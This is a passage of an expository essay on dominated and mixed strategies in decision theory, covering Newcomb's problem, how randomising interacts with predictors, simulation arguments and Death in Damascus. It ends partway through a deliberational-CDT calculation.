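# Dominated and Mixed Strategies in Newcomb-like Problems

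## Dominance, mixed strategies and predictors

Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose payoffs also depend on what other people choose. One of its least disputed pieces of advice is never to play a strictly dominated strategy, meaning one that some available alternative beats whatever the others do. In Newcomb-like problems, somebody has predicted what the agent will do, or somebody who reasons the same way faces the same choice, so the agent's act is evidence about something it does not cause. Agents who avoid dominated strategies can then end up poorer than agents who play them, and philosophers have argued since 1969 about whether that counts against the advice.

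A strategy can be dominated by a coin flip between two alternatives even when no single alternative dominates it. Whether an agent gains by flipping the coin depends on what the predictor can find out about the flip.

### Dominance, with and without a coin

Imagine a host who hides a coin in one hand. A guest may guess a hand, for $4 if the guess is right and nothing if it is wrong. The guest may also pass, for a certain $1, or walk out with nothing. These are the guest's payoffs in dollars:

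| | Coin in left hand | Coin in right hand |
|---|---|---|
| Guess left | 4 | 0 |
| Guess right | 0 | 4 |
| Pass | 1 | 1 |
| Walk out | 0 | 0 |

Passing has a higher payoff than walking out in both columns, so it strictly dominates walking out. In *A Primer on Strategic Games*, Apt (2011) defines strategy s as strictly dominating strategy s′ for a player when s gives that player a higher payoff than s′ against every combination of the other players' strategies. A single tie therefore rules out strict dominance. Guessing left does not strictly dominate walking out, because it has a higher payoff if the coin is on the left but the same payoff if the coin is on the right.

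Walking out is a dominated strategy because the guest would do better by passing wherever the coin is, so no information about the host could justify leaving.

No single action dominates passing, because guessing left does worse than passing when the coin is on the right, and guessing right does worse when it is on the left. But the guest can also choose between actions at random. A mixed strategy (or mixture) assigns a probability to each action, and its payoff is the average of the actions' payoffs, weighted by those probabilities. (A pure strategy is an action played for certain.) If the guest guesses each hand with probability 1/2, the average payoff is $2 in both columns, while passing pays $1. Passing is therefore strictly dominated, though only by a mixture. Any mixture of the two guesses that chooses left with probability between 1/4 and 3/4 dominates it.

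The calculation takes one column at a time and holds the host's coin fixed while the guest's coin is in the air. It does not account for the host moving their own coin in response.

A mixed strategy can be dominated even when none of the actions in it is. Echenique and Friedenberg (2026), in *Iterated Elimination of Dominated Mixed Strategies*, construct a game with two risky actions that pay 4 or 0 and a safe one that pays 2.1. Once they eliminate a dominated action of the opponent's, the safe action beats an even mixture of the risky ones, which averages 2. Every other mixture that puts some weight on both risky actions is also dominated, because moving a little probability from each of them to the safe action raises the payoff whichever remaining action the opponent takes. Yet neither risky action is dominated as a pure choice. An observer who sees only the action therefore cannot tell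 whether the player made an undominated pure choice or drew the action from a dominated mixture.

### Why no belief can rescue a dominated strategy

People rarely know what others will do, but they have beliefs about it. Pearce (1984), in *Rationalizable Strategic Behavior and the Problem of Perfection*, showed that in a finite two-player game, a pure strategy is strictly dominated, possibly by a mixture, exactly when it is not a best response to any belief about what the other player will do.

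The guessing game makes this easy to check. Let p be the guest's probability that the coin is in the left hand. Guessing left is then worth 4p, guessing right is worth 4(1 − p), and passing is worth 1. Whatever p is, one of the two guesses is worth at least 2, so no belief makes passing best. If passing were worth 2.1 instead, the even mixture would no longer beat it, and passing would be the best response for a guest whose p lies between 0.475 and 0.525.

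One direction of the result is obvious, since a strategy that does worse than another in every column also does worse on any weighted average of the columns. Apt proves the other direction with a geometric argument that he credits to Fudenberg and Tirole. Suppose that no mixture strictly dominates some action s. Each mixture can be plotted as a point whose coordinates are its gains over s against each of the opponent's actions. These points form a convex set, because averaging two mixtures gives another mixture. No point has all positive coordinates, since that mixture would strictly dominate s. By a standard theorem, a flat surface therefore separates the set from the region where every coordinate is positive. The slope of that surface gives a nonnegative weight for each opposing action. When scaled to add up to 1, these weights are probabilities, and they form a belief against which nothing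 does better than s.

With more than two players, the result requires allowing beliefs in which the opponents' actions are correlated. *The Many Faces of Rationalizability* notes that Osborne and Rubinstein state it this way for any finite number of players.

Pearce's result assumes that the player holds one belief and judges every option by it. A guest, for example, does not think that the coin is probably on the right if they guess left and probably on the left if they guess right. The dispute over Newcomb's problem is about whether to judge options by beliefs that change with the choice in this way.

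### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised the problem, and the philosopher Robert Nozick first discussed it in print in 1969. An agent faces a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take the opaque box alone ("one-boxing") or take both ("two-boxing"). A reliable predictor has already filled the opaque box if she predicted one-boxing and left it empty if she predicted two-boxing. The agent knows all this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* sets out the payoffs as follows:

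| | Predicted one-boxing | Predicted two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Two-boxing pays $1,000 more in each column, so it strictly dominates one-boxing. No mixture is needed.

Causal decision theory (CDT) reaches the same answer. Its rule is to choose the act with the best expected effects, holding fixed whatever the act does not cause. The prediction lies in the past, so a CDT agent gives "she predicted one-boxing" some probability q and uses that same q for both acts:

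- one box: q × $1,000,000
- both boxes: q × $1,000,000 + $1,000

The comparison does not depend on q. As in Pearce's reasoning, one-boxing is therefore not a best response to any fixed belief about the prediction.

Evidential decision theory (EDT) has a different rule, which is to choose the act with the best expected payoff conditional on its being chosen. MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, reduce it to a slogan: pick the action with the best "news value". Let R be the predictor's accuracy, the same for one-boxers and two-boxers. An EDT agent then calculates:

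- one box: R × $1,000,000
- both boxes: $1,000 + (1 − R) × $1,000,000

EDT gives one box a higher expected payoff than both whenever R is greater than 0.5005. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, gives the example of a predictor who is right 90 percent of the time, where the expected payoff is $900,000 for one box and $101,000 for both. An EDT agent takes one box even when the predictor does barely better than a coin toss. Nozick, by contrast, thought that opinion would divide only over a predictor who was almost certain to be right, and that everybody would take both boxes if the predictor were right 60 percent of the time.

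Both agents' arithmetic is correct. The EDT agent uses a different probability that the box is full in each line, because the choice is evidence about the contents. The CDT agent uses the same probability in both lines, because the choice does not affect the contents.

One-boxers point out that they end up richer than two-boxers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the usual reply, that the problem is an odd one that rewards irrationality. A defender of CDT can grant that it would be wise to cultivate a disposition to one-box before the predictor makes her prediction, but still insist that it is irrational to leave $1,000 behind once the boxes are on the table.

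Wolpert and Benford (2010), in *What does Newcomb's paradox teach us?*, argue that one-boxers and two-boxers are playing different games, so there is no conflict between them to settle. The one-boxer lets the predictor fix how the prediction depends on the choice, while the two-boxer treats the choice and the prediction as statistically independent. These assumptions contradict each other for almost any level of accuracy, so anyone who states the problem has to pick one. Neal objects that describing the two-boxer's game this way removes the predictor's skill, and without that skill there is no Newcomb problem. He adds that a CDT agent need only assume that the choice does not influence the prediction, and the two can still be correlated. The objection seems right, but one feature of Wolpert and Benford's model is worth keeping: in both games, the player chooses a probability of taking each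 option rather than simply choosing an option.

### Functional decision theory and ratifiability

*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares 2017) proposed a third rule. An agent that follows functional decision theory (FDT) chooses as if its choice fixes the output of its decision procedure wherever that procedure is run or predicted. An accurate predictor has something like a copy of the procedure in her head. So when an FDT agent imagines two-boxing, it also imagines that the opaque box is empty, and it therefore takes one box.

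FDT and EDT give different advice when a lesion causes both a love of smoking and cancer, while smoking itself is harmless. On the standard account, an EDT agent gives up smoking because smoking would be evidence of cancer. An FDT agent smokes, since a lesion does not model anybody's reasoning. Yudkowsky and Soares reject the complaint that Newcomb's problem rewards irrationality. They argue that the predictor responds to what agents will do, and that any agent can get the million by predictably taking one box. This answers the charge of unfairness well, but it is a weaker answer to the two-boxer's actual argument, which concerns the $1,000 still available after the prediction.

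Richard Jeffrey introduced ratifiability as a test for options, hoping to steer evidential reasoners away from choices such as one-boxing. Skyrms (1990), in *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision*, describes a ratifiable act as one that is "optimal if chosen". More exactly, act A is ratifiable if it is still optimal by CDT's standard once the agent believes that it will choose A. One-boxing fails because an agent who is sure of taking only the opaque box expects it to be full, and so expects to get $1,001,000 by taking both. Two-boxing passes because an agent who expects the opaque box to be empty does best to collect the $1,000.

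Some problems have no ratifiable act. Skyrms describes a "Mean Demon" who predicts the agent's choice. If the prediction is correct, the agent loses 50 for the first act or 100 for the second, and otherwise loses nothing. As soon as the agent becomes confident of doing either act, the other looks better. Skyrms stipulates that mixed strategies are unavailable. Otherwise, the agent could use a random draw that the demon could not foresee, choose the first act with probability 2/3, and face an expected loss of about 33 whichever act the demon had predicted.

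### What the other side can see

"Out of the demon's sight" needs more care than it usually gets. People who say that a randomiser is "observable" may have quite different things in mind, and the differences decide whether randomising is worth anything. In the guessing game, where passing always pays $1, the host's knowledge has these effects on a guest who picks a hand by a fair flip:

| Condition | The other side's position | The guest's lowest expected payoff |
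|---|---|---|
| Nothing seen | Knows neither the probabilities nor the action that will be drawn | $2 |
| Observed mixture | Knows the probabilities but not the action that will be drawn | $2 |
| Foreseen outcome | Knows which action the randomiser will produce | $0 |
| Penalised randomising | Detects or predicts that the agent randomises and worsens the payoffs for that reason | $2 less the penalty |

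A private randomiser is a source of chance whose outcome the other side cannot predict or observe before acting. An agent can have one even if the other side knows the exact probabilities.

*Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024) describes a game of rock-paper-scissors in which Bob sends a robot to play for him and Alice can pay to simulate the robot first. The robot plays each move with probability 1/3. If the simulation shows Alice only this mixed strategy, it doesn't help her, because any move she picks is equally likely to win, lose or draw. If it shows her the move the robot is about to play, she can win every round.

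Knowing the mixture doesn't help the opponent here because the mixture is optimal. If a robot instead plays rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each, an opponent who knows only those proportions can exploit it by playing paper, which wins half the rounds and loses a quarter. The timing of the randomisation also matters. Suppose that Bob rolls a die at home and then sends a robot that can play only rock, only paper or only scissors. His choice is just as random as before, but as Kovařík and colleagues point out, Alice now learns the move from either sort of simulation, because the die has already been rolled when she simulates the robot.

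If the host can foresee the guest's random draw, randomizing has a lower average payoff and no longer dominates passing. Besides "left" and "right", the host now has the strategy "put the coin in whichever hand the guest will not name". Against that strategy, both guesses and every mixture of them pay nothing, while passing still pays $1. So passing, which a coin flip dominated in the original table, is undominated in the new game. The theorem behind the original result is still correct, but applying it to the old table doesn't justify flipping a coin in the new game.

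Penalising randomisation works differently, since the host need not know anything about the draw. With a penalty, a mixture's expected payoff is no longer the average of its actions' payoffs. In the guessing game, a fair coin flip still beats passing only if the penalty is under $1. Nozick included a severe penalty in Newcomb's problem by specifying that the predictor leaves the opaque box empty for anyone who randomises.

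Which condition holds depends on the predictor's methods as well as the agent's coin. Neal considers an agent who takes one box if the digits of their phone number add up to an even number. The result may be as good as random to the agent, who has never done the sum, but a predictor who can simulate the agent's thoughts in detail might foresee it. A predictor who also simulated the room accurately enough might even foresee how a real coin lands. Decision theorists often avoid the matter by considering only agents who do not randomise. MacDermott and colleagues follow that convention, and remark that one can represent a randomising agent as an agent who looks at a source of randomness before deciding. Who else can look at the source, and when, then determines whether the agent is choosing an action or a mixture that others may already have anticipated.

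## Newcomb's problem with a coin

In the standard problem, the player takes either one box or both. Suppose the player may also choose by flipping a weighted coin, and let q now be the probability of taking one box. The predictor still acts first, but the usual description of the problem leaves open what she puts in the opaque box for a player who will flip a coin. People have filled this gap in at least five ways.

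As long as the contents of the opaque box stay fixed, the player gains by lowering q. Taking both boxes adds $1,000, so a player who does it with probability 1 − q adds 1,000(1 − q) on average, whether the opaque box is full or empty. In the original table, then, every mixture of the two options strictly dominates one-boxing, and two-boxing strictly dominates every mixture. What the player can actually earn depends on how the contents vary with q:

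| Rule | When the predictor fills the opaque box | Expected payoff in dollars | With a fair coin | Best q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foreseen outcome | If the coin is going to select one box | 1,000,000q + 1,000(1 − q) | 500,500 | 1 |
| Matching odds | With probability q | 1,000,000q + 1,000(1 − q) | 500,500 | 1 |
| Majority | If q is at least 1/2 | 1,000,000 + 1,000(1 − q) if q is at least 1/2, otherwise 1,000(1 − q) | 1,000,500 | 1/2 |
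| Any chance | Unless q = 0 | 1,000,000 + 1,000(1 − q) if q is above 0, otherwise 1,000 | 1,000,500 | None |
| Nozick's clause | Only if the player takes one box without randomising | 1,000(1 − q) for anyone who randomises | 500 | 1 |

The formula for matching odds comes from the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. The rest is original arithmetic from the standard payoffs.

Under every rule, lowering q by one percentage point adds $10 to the player's expected winnings from the transparent box. Under matching odds, it also lowers the expected contents of the opaque box by $10,000, so the player should keep q at 1. Under the majority rule, the opaque box's contents don't change until q drops below 1/2, so a player who would otherwise take one box can gain an average of $500 by flipping a fair coin. Under the any-chance rule, no strategy is best, because lowering q raises the expected winnings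 as long as q stays above 0. A player expects $1,000,990 with q = 0.01 and $1,000,999 with q = 0.001, but gets $1,000 with q = 0.

### What the player learns from the coin

The foreseen-outcome and matching-odds rules have the same average payoff for every q, but different payoff distributions. A predictor who foresees how a fair coin will land is always right, so the player leaves with either $1,000,000 or $1,000. Under matching odds, the predictor is right only half the time, so the player may also leave with $1,001,000 or nothing, and each of the four results has probability 1/4.

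Aaronson introduced matching odds in *PHYS771 Lecture 18*, when a student asked why the player could not escape the paradox by flipping a coin. With probability q² the box is full and the player takes only that box, with probability q(1 − q) it is full and the player takes both boxes, and with probability (1 − q)² it is empty and the player takes both. In the remaining case the player gets nothing. Multiplying each probability by its payoff and adding the results gives the formula in the table. Since q = 1 maximises it, Aaronson concluded that randomness makes no real difference to the problem. In the comments under an earlier blog post, *Dude, it's like you read my mind*, he also wrote that quantum randomness in the player's brain would not help, because the predictor needs only the probabilities.

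Aaronson is right about the average, but the coin changes what the player's action reveals about the opaque box. When the predictor foresees how the coin will land, the player can infer the box's contents from the flip. Under matching odds, a player who knows q learns nothing about the contents from the flip, because the predictor did not use the player's coin to decide whether to fill the box. If q is 0.9, the box is full with probability 0.9 both before and after the coin lands.

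In this problem, EDT's recommendation depends on whether the agent compares actions or mixtures. An agent that knows q is 0.9 and then compares actions expects $900,000 from taking one box and $901,000 from taking both, so it takes both, even if the coin has just selected one-boxing. An agent that compares mixtures treats the choice of q as evidence about the box's contents, expects the most from q = 1, and takes one box.

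If the agent who compares actions always overrules the coin in favour of taking both boxes, then it was certain to take both. Its true q is 0, and a predictor who knows the true odds leaves the opaque box empty. A mixture is available only to an agent who will do what the coin selects, even when ignoring the coin would gain it $1,000.

The split also depends on the agent knowing its own odds. Suppose an agent thinks its q is equally likely to be 0.9 or 0.1. Taking one box is evidence for the higher value and raises the probability that the opaque box is full to 0.82, while taking both lowers it to 0.18. An EDT agent who compares actions therefore expects $820,000 from one box and $181,000 from both, so it one-boxes after all.

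Defenders of EDT make a similar argument about the smoking lesion. Neal discusses this argument, called the "tickle defense". A smoker who notices the craving already has evidence of the lesion, so lighting the cigarette adds no further evidence. Likewise, a player who knows q already has the evidence about the box before acting.

CDT recommends two-boxing for certain under all five rules. A CDT agent holds fixed the probability b that the opaque box is full, so a mixture is worth 1,000,000b + 1,000(1 − q), which is highest when q is 0. Under the majority rule, the agent therefore gets $1,000, while a fair coin would have earned $1,000,500 on average. Two-boxing for certain is also the only ratifiable strategy, because an agent who expects to play any other mixture would expect $1,000 more from taking both boxes than from taking one.

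### Is Nozick's clause arbitrary?

Nozick's clause, set out in a note to his 1969 paper, applies to conscious randomising, such as flipping a coin or waiting to see whether the next object in view is blue. The clause appears again in *Reflections on Newcomb's problem*, Gardner's 1974 *Scientific American* column, in which Nozick answered readers' letters. Of the first 148 readers who tried to resolve the paradox, 89 would take one box, 37 would take both, and five proposed to cheat. One of these five imagined a player who scans the boxes with a device and wins by doing something the predictor had not anticipated and was not allowed to take into account. Nozick asked what stopped the predictor from taking it into account, and one could ask the same about a coin flip.

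Neal thinks the clause is unmotivated. He says everyone would find it odd if the predictor withheld the million from players whose deliberations involved logarithms, and it seems just as odd to rule out a way of choosing that people commonly use in games. But he also shows that players with an unpredictable coin cause trouble for the standard description of the problem.

Suppose that half of all players take one box with probability 0.8 and the other half with probability 0.2. A predictor who can tell the two groups apart and predicts each player's more likely action is right about 80 percent of the players who take one box and 80 percent of those who take both. To an outside observer, this looks like an ordinary Newcomb problem with accuracy 0.8, where an EDT agent would expect $800,000 from taking one box and $201,000 from taking both.

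A player who has settled on one-boxing with probability 0.8 knows that the predictor must have predicted one-boxing, so the opaque box is full. The prediction is then certainly right if the player takes one box and certainly wrong if the player takes both. This violates Neal's standard condition that nothing a player knows should change the probability of a correct prediction given either action. He therefore considers a weaker condition, that only the overall probability of a correct prediction has to stay the same. This condition is met, since 1 × 0.8 + 0 × 0.2 = 0.8.

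The same problem arises with other numbers. Suppose a predictor is right with probability R whichever action the player takes, and the player's coin is independent of her prediction. When the coin selects one box, she predicts one-boxing with probability R, and when it selects two, she predicts two-boxing with probability R. Because her prediction is independent of the coin, these are also her overall probabilities of making each prediction. They have to add up to 1, so R is 1/2. Wolpert and Benford prove a version of this and conclude that a player who is free to set the odds regardless of the prediction can change how accurate the predictor is.

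Nozick needed some rule about coins, because no predictor can do better than chance on both of a player's possible actions if the player uses a private randomiser. But the penalty he chose, an empty box, is arbitrary. Matching the coin's odds would also have left one-boxers with no reason to flip a coin, and it would not have taken the million away from a player whose coin was almost certain to select one box. The drawback of matching, as Neal points out, is that the predictor may be right only half the time. Under Nozick's clause, however, it is hard even to say what a correct prediction would be, because a player whose coin selects one box does what one-boxers do and still finds the box empty.

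Under the majority rule, a convinced one-boxer has a reason to randomise, worth $500. Neal is therefore too quick to suggest that most discussions can ignore randomising. Neal argues that the usual arguments lead people to prefer either one box or both, and that neither group has a reason to randomise.

### Quantum dice

A forum post called *Cheating Omega* bases a strategy on that $500 (Omega is the forum's name for the predictor). The player plans to make two quantum coin flips after the predictor has filled the boxes, and to take both boxes only if both flips come up tails. The predictor cannot know how the flips will turn out. One-boxing has probability 3/4, so *Cheating Omega* argues that the predictor must predict one-boxing and fill the box. The player then gets $1,000,000 three times out of four and $1,001,000 otherwise, for an average of $1,000,250. With finer control over the odds,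 the player could lower the probability of one-boxing towards 1/2 and raise the average towards $1,000,500.

The author tries the same strategy against weaker predictors, who make their best guess and then sometimes reverse it at random:

| How often the predictor keeps her best guess | One box | Both boxes | Two quantum flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always | $1,000,000 | $1,000 | $1,000,250 |
| 99 percent | $990,000 | $11,000 | $990,250 |
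| 50.1 percent | $501,000 | $500,000 | $501,250 |
| 50 percent | $500,000 | $501,000 | $500,250 |

The post gives $500,500 for taking both boxes in the last row, but the correct figure is $501,000, which is half of $1,001,000 plus half of $1,000. Deciding by the flips is always worth $250 more than one-boxing, because the player takes the transparent box a quarter of the time and the predictor's best guess never changes. The argument doesn't need the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, although the post starts from it. Any dice will work if the predictor can't foresee the rolls. An ordinary computer's random numbers are not good enough, since a capable predictor could reproduce the sequence.

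The calculation is correct under the majority rule, and that rule is reasonable, since a predictor who knows the odds and wants to be right as often as possible will always bet on the likelier action. But the usual description of the problem doesn't require her to predict this way, and commenters on the post proposed other rules. One cited Nozick's clause, under which the two-flip player would average $250 in total. Another had the predictor remove money from the box in proportion to the chance of two-boxing, which has the same expected payoff as matching odds and makes the flips a loss of almost a quarter of a million dollars. A third imagined an opaque box entangled with the quantum coins, so that it holds the million exactly when the coins select one box, which has the same effect as the foreseen-outcome rule.

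The author objected that these replies change the deal. This is fair against the entangled box, whose contents are not settled until the flips. It is weaker against the others, because the original deal didn't specify what happens to people who flip coins, so the rule "fill the box if one-boxing is more likely" is as much an addition as the critics' proposals. Newcomb's problem remains Newcomb-like when the player has quantum dice, contrary to the author's claim, because even under the majority rule, nearly all of the money still depends on the predictor expecting one-boxing to be the more likely action.

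One commenter wanted the predictor to fill the box only for players who are certain to take it alone. Someone replied that nobody is certain to do anything, since the player might die first, and the commenter settled for a threshold of 99.95 percent. With a threshold of t, the coin can add at most $1,000(1 − t). The quantum-dice argument therefore still works in principle, but at 99.95 percent the gain is at most fifty cents per game.

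Another post on the same forum, *How to formalize predictors*, considers three things the predictor might learn about a player who flips a coin. She might know the odds, as under the majority and any-chance rules, or she might know the outcome. She might instead draw a random sample with the same odds as the player's decision, which may differ from the actual decision. Under the matching-odds rule, she fills the box according to one such sample.

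The author prefers a predictor who samples. A predictor who foresees outcomes has to predict every source of randomness the player could use, which seems like a lot to ask. A predictor who knows the exact odds can adopt the any-chance rule and leave the player without a best strategy. Commenters were not convinced that either point was decisive. One suggested stating which kind of predictor a problem involves and checking whether the answer changes. Another observed that a decision theory can rank the available options correctly even when no option is best. This seems right, and it means the any-chance rule is awkward but not incoherent. Still, the author has a good reply. A predictor can sample repeatedly and learn the odds as closely as she likes, without ever having the infinite precision needed to tell a tiny chance of one-boxing from none.

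Sampling also makes the predictor unnecessary. The player instead makes two decisions, one that determines whether the box is filled and one that determines which money to take, and cannot tell which decision is which.

### When the player may be the simulation

Aaronson argues that to sample somebody's decision, a predictor would have to run a copy of the person. A player could base the choice on anything, such as the number of letters in a teacher's name, so a predictor who always gets the choice right must also be able to predict everything else about the player. Aaronson therefore calls this prediction a "you-complete" problem. If the predictor runs a copy, the player facing the boxes cannot tell whether they are the original. A copy's decision to take both boxes causes the opaque box to be empty, so Aaronson would take only the opaque box.

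Neal develops this argument in detail. He thinks ordinary statistics about groups of people could produce a moderately accurate predictor, and that players facing one should take both boxes. Accuracy of, say, 99.99 percent would need a detailed simulation of the player's thoughts. He also assumes a functionalist view of consciousness, on which a good enough simulation is itself conscious.

Suppose there is one simulation, and the player thinks they are equally likely to be the simulated person or the real one. If the player is real, taking one box instead of both causes a loss of $1,000. If the player is simulated, it causes the real player to gain $1,000,000. The expected effect is −$1,000 × 1/2 + $1,000,000 × 1/2, or $499,500 in favour of one box. This calculation does not use the predictor's accuracy and counts only causal effects, so a CDT agent takes one box.

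A CDT agent who takes one box here has not chosen a dominated strategy. Two-boxing does not dominate one-boxing for somebody who may be the simulation, because in half of the cases taking both boxes empties the opaque one. One could object that this is no longer Newcomb's problem, since the argument for taking both boxes was that the choice cannot affect the contents, and now perhaps it can. Neal accepts that one may read the problem so as to exclude simulated players, but he doubts that a nearly perfect predictor is possible on that reading.

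A better objection is that the player may have good reason to think they are real rather than simulated. A commenter on Aaronson's blog pointed out that the predictor only has to forecast which boxes the player takes, which might require modelling only a small part of the brain. The commenter added that if Aaronson's argument became famous, the predictor could just check whether the player knew and accepted it. Neal concedes that if simulations are not conscious, a conscious player knows they are not one and should treat the prediction like any other statistical forecast. But with these payoffs, one-boxing is better for a CDT agent who gives a probability of more than 1 in 1,001 to being the simulation. Someone who is fairly confident that simulations are not conscious could easily still give it that much.

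The argument also assumes that the simulated player cares about the real one, since a simulated person whom the predictor is about to switch off gets nothing from the million. Neal notes that a player with no concern for the real player should decide as if they were real, in which case CDT again favours taking both boxes. He finds such indifference bizarre, and perhaps incoherent, because a person changes from minute to minute and would have to be equally indifferent to their own future self. This does not obviously follow, since people may care about their own futures because of a continuity they do not share with a copy. But the argument does not depend on this claim, because even slight concern for the real player is enough. With one simulation and even odds, a simulated player does better by taking one box if they value the real player's dollars at a little over a thousandth of their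 own.

Neal then lets the simulations be unreliable. A predictor who can't measure a brain perfectly might run three simulations with some randomness in them and go with the majority. Suppose that the real player and the three simulated ones each take one box with probability q, independently. At least two of the simulated players take one box with probability 3q²(1 − q) + q³, and the real player's expected payoff is

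1,000,000 × [3q² − 2q³] + 1,000(1 − q).

The expected payoff is highest at q = 0.99983, where it is $1,000,000.08, eight cents more than from certain one-boxing. Randomising helps because a single simulation that takes both boxes does no harm, and two simulations rarely take both boxes in the same game. At this q, the player takes both boxes about once in 6,000 games, which adds an average of roughly 17 cents a game. The rare games in which two simulations take both boxes reduce that average by about 8 cents.

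The gain is only eight cents, but the result matters because no player in this game has a reason to regret the flip. A player facing the boxes is real with probability 1/4, in which case taking one box loses $1,000. With probability 3/4 they are simulated, and their choice matters only if the other two simulations disagree, which happens with probability 2q(1 − q). At q = 0.99983 the expected loss and expected gain are equal, so the player is indifferent. Neal notes that CDT and EDT agree here because the player's beliefs about the others depend on the known q and not on how this particular coin lands. He adds that the mixture is stable, since a player who considers a slightly higher q has a reason to lower it, and one who considers a slightly lower q has a reason to raise it.

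Like Neal's mixture, taking both boxes with certainty is a stable answer. If all four players do this, no single simulated player can change the majority, so each does best to keep taking both. CDT therefore permits the mixture without requiring it. An agent that starts out almost sure its copies will two-box can conclude that it should two-box too, and so get $1,000.

Neal stops at three simulations. With 101, the same calculation gives a best q of about 0.70 and a gain over certain one-boxing of about $287. As the predictor runs more simulations, she learns the player's odds more exactly, and the best q moves towards 1/2, its value under the majority rule.

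## Death in Damascus and the coin that costs money

Unlike Newcomb's problem, Death in Damascus has no action that beats the other in every column, and each choice is evidence that the other would have been better. The case comes from Gibbard and Harper's *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility* (1978), which took it from an older story. The online notes *Death in Damascus* trace one version to Somerset Maugham's 1934 play *Sheppey*. In the story, a man meets Death in Damascus. Death looks surprised, then says that he is coming for the man tomorrow. The man flees to Aleppo, where Death knocks on his door the next day and explains that he was surprised because he had known all along that their appointment was in Aleppo.

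Gibbard and Harper add some rules. Death works from an appointment book, which he fills in weeks ahead on the basis of highly reliable predictions. A person dies if and only if the book names the city they are in at the appointed time. The traveller knows this, and knows that the book has an entry for tomorrow. If survival is worth 10 and death 0, the payoffs are:

| | Death in Aleppo | Death in Damascus |
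|---|---|---|
| Go to Aleppo | 0 | 10 |
| Stay in Damascus | 10 | 0 |

Suppose Death is right 90 percent of the time, whichever city the traveller picks. EDT then values each city at 1 and is indifferent between them.

If p is the traveller's probability that Death is in Damascus, CDT values Aleppo at 10p and Damascus at 10(1 − p). Unlike in Newcomb's problem, CDT's recommendation depends on the agent's beliefs about the prediction, and those beliefs change with the choice. A traveller who is sure of going to Aleppo has p = 0.1, and so values Aleppo at 1 and Damascus at 9. A traveller who is sure of staying has the opposite values. Neither city is ratifiable, because being sure of choosing one makes the other more valuable.

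### A merchant with a coin

Arif Ahmed added a third option in "Dicing with Death" (2014). For a small fee Δ, a merchant will toss a fair coin and send the traveller to Aleppo on heads and to Damascus on tails. Death may have foreseen that the traveller would buy the toss, but he cannot foresee how the coin lands. Wherever Death waits, the traveller has a half chance of surviving, so buying the toss has an expected value of 5 − Δ.

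EDT recommends buying the coin at any price below 4, because the coin is worth 5 − Δ and either city is worth 1. CDT recommends against buying it at any price, because at least one city is always worth 5 or more and the coin is always worth less. Aleppo is worth more than 5 if p is above 1/2, Damascus is if p is below 1/2, and both are worth 5 if p is exactly 1/2. Ahmed concludes that CDT is false, since nine in ten of the travellers who pick a city die, compared with half of those who pay for the coin.

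In *On Dicing with Death* (2018), an undergraduate dissertation that reproduces Ahmed's table, Lu accepts the calculation but disputes Ahmed's premise that buying the coin is the only rational choice.

### Why no belief makes the coin worth buying

A free 50/50 mixture of the two cities yields 5 on average wherever Death is, while the merchant's coin yields 5 − Δ. The free mixture therefore strictly dominates the paid coin, as Lu remarks in a footnote. Neither city alone dominates the coin, because each yields 0 if Death is there. The mixture doesn't have to be exactly even. With a fee of 1, any mixture that chooses Aleppo with probability between 0.4 and 0.6 yields more than the coin's 4 wherever Death is. Because the paid coin is strictly dominated, Pearce's result implies that no fixed belief about where Death is can make it the best option.

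The free mixture dominates the coin only when payoffs are averaged over heads and tails. Ahmed's table has separate columns for heads and tails, and the coin yields 10 − Δ in the columns where it sends the traveller to the safe city. The free mixture yields 5 in all four columns, so it doesn't dominate the coin in that table. The averaging is allowed because the coin is fair wherever Death is. A traveller who thought the coin would probably pick the safe city would be right to buy it, but the rules exclude that belief.

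CDT's refusal doesn't depend on whether the traveller can play the free mixture. For every p, one of the cities is worth at least 5, and the mixture is just a quick way to prove this. But a traveller who turns down 5 − Δ because an option worth 5 is available should have a way to get the 5.

### Is there a free mixture?

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz wrote a blog reply to Ahmed, also called *Dicing with death*, that separates the possibilities by what Death can foresee. A traveller who is torn between the cities must break the tie somehow, and perhaps Death can predict how. Schwarz assumes an infallible Death. With a Death who is right 90 percent of the time about any draw he can foresee, the average payoffs are:

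| Draws that Death can foresee | Free even mixture | Paid coin |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 5 | 5 − Δ |
| Only the merchant's coin | 5 | 1 − Δ |
| Only the traveller's own draw | 1 | 5 − Δ |
| Both | 1 | 1 − Δ |

If Death can't foresee the traveller's own draw, paying the merchant wastes money. Schwarz counts these cases against EDT because he thinks an EDT agent would pay for the coin when Death can foresee neither draw. That seems unfair, since an EDT agent who could choose the free mixture would also value it at 5 and take it. An EDT agent would pay only if she couldn't choose that mixture, which Schwarz allows a CDT agent to choose.

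Ahmed's argument requires Death to foresee the traveller's own draw but not the merchant's coin. Death then has an extra strategy, like the host who could foresee the guest's draw, so the free mixture no longer dominates paying for the coin.

The story assumes that Death can foresee a choice the traveller randomises mentally but not the toss of the merchant's coin. Lu sees no principled reason why people could not randomise in their heads, and adds that a traveller with a penny to spend on the merchant could flip the penny instead. But the case is strange rather than contradictory, because a good enough predictor might foresee a mental draw or even the toss of an ordinary penny. If the merchant's coin is truly indeterministic, as the story says, the fee buys a randomiser hidden from Death, which the traveller doesn't otherwise have.

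### Deliberating until the odds are even

Many defenders of CDT say that Ahmed stops the traveller's reasoning too early. On their view, known as deliberational CDT, an agent should keep updating its beliefs as its inclination changes, and act only once those beliefs settle. Otherwise it may act on a calculation whose conclusion undermines the beliefs behind it. Lu credits the idea to Skyrms and the later versions to Frank Arntzenius (2008) and James Joyce (2012).

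Let x be the traveller's current probability of staying in Damascus, with the coin set aside for now. Death is in Damascus with probability 0.9x + 0.1(1 − x), so:

- going to Aleppo is worth 1 + 8x
- staying in Damascus is worth 9 − 8x

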